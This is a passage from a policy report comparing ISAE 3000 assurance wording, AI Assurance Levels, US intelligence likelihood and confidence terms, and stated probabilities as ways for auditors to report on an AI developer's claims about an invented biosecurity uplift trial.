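| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides | The peak of existing practice; recommended as a baseline for advanced AI generally | Risks elsewhere in the company, and false or missing information from the company |
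| AAL-2 | Obtains more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Serious deception by the company |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible | Serious deception, which only AAL-4 is meant to rule out |
| AAL-4 | Rules out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | Errors of judgement, which no amount of access removes |

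Access under this scheme can extend to a model's internal workings, its training, the company's use of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The auditors should also be able to choose their own criteria instead of only checking against the company's. An auditor under ISAE 3000, by contrast, normally reaches a conclusion about a measurement the company designed.

The AALs therefore grade several things together: how much of the company the auditor examined, how much the auditor could see, and how well the auditor's methods would withstand deception. ISAE 3000 grades only the confidence behind a conclusion on a particular statement. A verifier who re-marked every attempt could give reasonable assurance on the developer's 10-point figure yet learn nothing about the rest of the company, and that work might rank at the lowest AAL. Another auditor could spend months examining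 the whole company at AAL-2 and re-mark only a few attempts.

Combining these qualities into a single number is convenient but makes the result hard to interpret. One auditor might see every training record but interview no staff, while another might interview 50 people but be unable to open the records. Both audits might fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2 for different reasons, and a reader who wanted to know whether someone had hidden a failed trial's results would care which auditor had done the work. Separate grades for scope, access and resistance to deception would help that reader more directly.

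The emphasis on deception is still an advantage. Auditors working under ISAE 3000 must be sceptical, but reasonable assurance does not rule out a careful fraud, as the Wirecard case showed. A developer holds nearly all the evidence about a withheld biology finding, so readers have good reason to ask whether the verifier would have noticed forged or missing records.

The AALs do not remove the problem of negative wording, because the model conclusion for AAL-1 is negative in form, like that of a limited assurance report. "AAL-1" could also sound more impressive than "limited", since readers who do not know the scale cannot tell whether 1 is the highest or lowest level.

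METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic came closer than its earlier reviews to the access that AAL-2 requires, but it covered only one kind of risk and so lacked the required breadth. Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to fund research and pilot audits that would make AAL-3 and AAL-4 feasible.

### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

American intelligence agencies also publish conclusions based on evidence the public cannot see. Their analytic standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets numerical ranges for the terms analysts use to describe likelihood. "Almost no chance" means 1% to 5%, "unlikely" 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" 45% to 55%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. Analysts can separately state low, moderate or high confidence, depending on the quality of their sources and reasoning. The directive prohibits them from stating likelihood and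 confidence in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two.

Supporters of this system value the separation. An analyst might think an event equally unlikely whether the evidence is several excellent sources or one doubtful report, and someone deciding whether to collect more evidence needs to know which. Assurance levels cannot show this difference for the danger itself, because the verifier gives a conclusion only on the developer's statement.

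In the invented case, a verifier could be highly confident that 15 of 50 novices succeeded with the model and 10 of 50 without it, but much less sure that the model raises the success rate of similar novices by more than 10 percentage points. If every success rate seemed equally plausible before the trial, these results imply a probability of about 48% that the true increase is above 10 points. An intelligence analyst would call that a roughly even chance, and might report low confidence in the judgement because it rests on a single unrepeated trial.

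By the same calculation, there is about an 87% chance that the model helps at all and about an 11% chance that it adds more than 20 points. Legislators deciding on safeguards would probably find these figures more useful than an opinion that the developer counted correctly. But the figures depend on the starting assumption and cover only the tasks in the trial, not an attack.

The intelligence terms have also failed in public. In October 2002 a classified US estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but inspectors later found no active programmes. In 2004 a Senate committee criticised the agencies for leaving many of the analysts' caveats and disagreements out of the unclassified version. A public version of a biosecurity report could mislead in the same way if its editors removed the doubts along with the hazardous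 details.

News coverage can omit the confidence level even when an agency states it. In January 2025 the CIA assessed, with low confidence, that COVID-19 was more likely to have come from research than from nature. Some headlines reported only that the agency now favoured a laboratory leak. Other agencies had reached the opposite conclusion, also with low confidence. Partisan readers could choose the agency they preferred, and a developer's supporters and critics could do the same with two verifiers who disagreed.

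A smaller problem with borrowing the terms is that readers of assurance reports could confuse "moderate confidence", which describes the quality of the evidence for an analyst's judgement, with "moderate assurance", an older American term for limited assurance. A verifier that used both systems in one report would have to define its terms carefully.

### Stating a probability

A verifier could avoid such terms by writing, "We think there is a 7% chance that the developer's statement is materially wrong." People who favour numerical probabilities point out that words mean different things to different readers. In the 1950s, Sherman Kent's colleagues at the CIA's estimates office agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When Kent, who led the office, asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

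Numbers also let outsiders hold a verifier to account. If a verifier puts the chance of error at 7% for each of 100 statements, about seven should turn out to be wrong. If 20 are wrong, the verifier was too confident. Legislators could also base decisions on the number, for example by relaxing a safeguard only if the chance of error is below 9%.

This kind of scoring would work slowly for biosecurity findings because there will be few reports. Suppose a verifier claims a 7% error rate but is actually wrong 20% of the time. After 20 reports, there is still about a 21% chance that it will have been wrong no more than twice, which would look acceptable. This calculation assumes that every error is discovered, but many may never be if the evidence stays secret.

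The auditors object that the number would look like a measurement, although it rests on guesses. It would be more honest to give a range such as "5% to 15%", provided the verifier explained that it was a judgement. Giving no number is also a problem, because readers will form their own estimates from "reasonable" or "limited", and the experiments suggest that those estimates are often poor.

A probability is also useless if readers do not know which event it refers to. A headline reading "7% risk from AI model" would present the chance that a statement about a trial is wrong as the chance of a biological attack. The verifier should name the event in the same sentence as the number.

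### The invented case on each scale

The wording below describes the developer's trial in the terms of each scale. The 7% and 22% come from the earlier calculation, which used invented inputs, and the 48% comes from the trial results alone.

| Scale | What the verifier might write | What the scale grades | What a reader could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000, reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the developer's statement is fairly stated." | Confidence in the statement about the trial | The trial was too small to establish the model's true effect |
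| ISAE 3000, limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is not fairly stated." | The same, with less work behind it | How much less work the verifier did |
| AI Assurance Levels | "In this AAL-1 audit, we relied on the developer's records and found no reason to doubt its statement." | Scope, access and resistance to deception together | How thoroughly the auditor checked the 10-point figure |
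| US intelligence terms | "There is a roughly even chance that the model raises such novices' success by more than 10 points. Our confidence in this judgement is low." | The likelihood of the effect and, separately, the quality of the evidence | Whether anyone checked the developer's records |
| Stated probability | "The chance that the statement is materially wrong is about 7%" (or 22% after limited assurance). "The chance that the true increase is above 10 points is about 48%." | The chance of each named event | How much judgement lies behind the numbers |

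The clean opinion and the 48% can both be right because they concern different questions. If likelihood terms replaced the ISAE 3000 levels, legislators would learn more about the model but would not learn whether an independent person had checked the records. With the AALs, they would learn more about the verifier's access but less about how well it had tested this figure.

Legislators could therefore keep the ISAE 3000 conclusion and require two additions. The verifier would list what it examined, what it could not see and what it took on the developer's word, without reducing this to one number. The legislators' scientific advisers would then publish a probability range for the model's actual effect and explain how they reached it. This would keep the estimate separate from the verifier's opinion, and an accounting firm would not have to make a judgement about biology in its own name.

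The order of information in the public report may matter as much as the scale. Many participants in the experiments failed to notice basic facts, so the first lines should state the main limits in plain words: "We checked the developer's results and found them correctly reported. The trial was too small to show whether the model's real effect is above or below 10 points." A reader who stopped there would at least not mistake the opinion for a finding that the model is safe.
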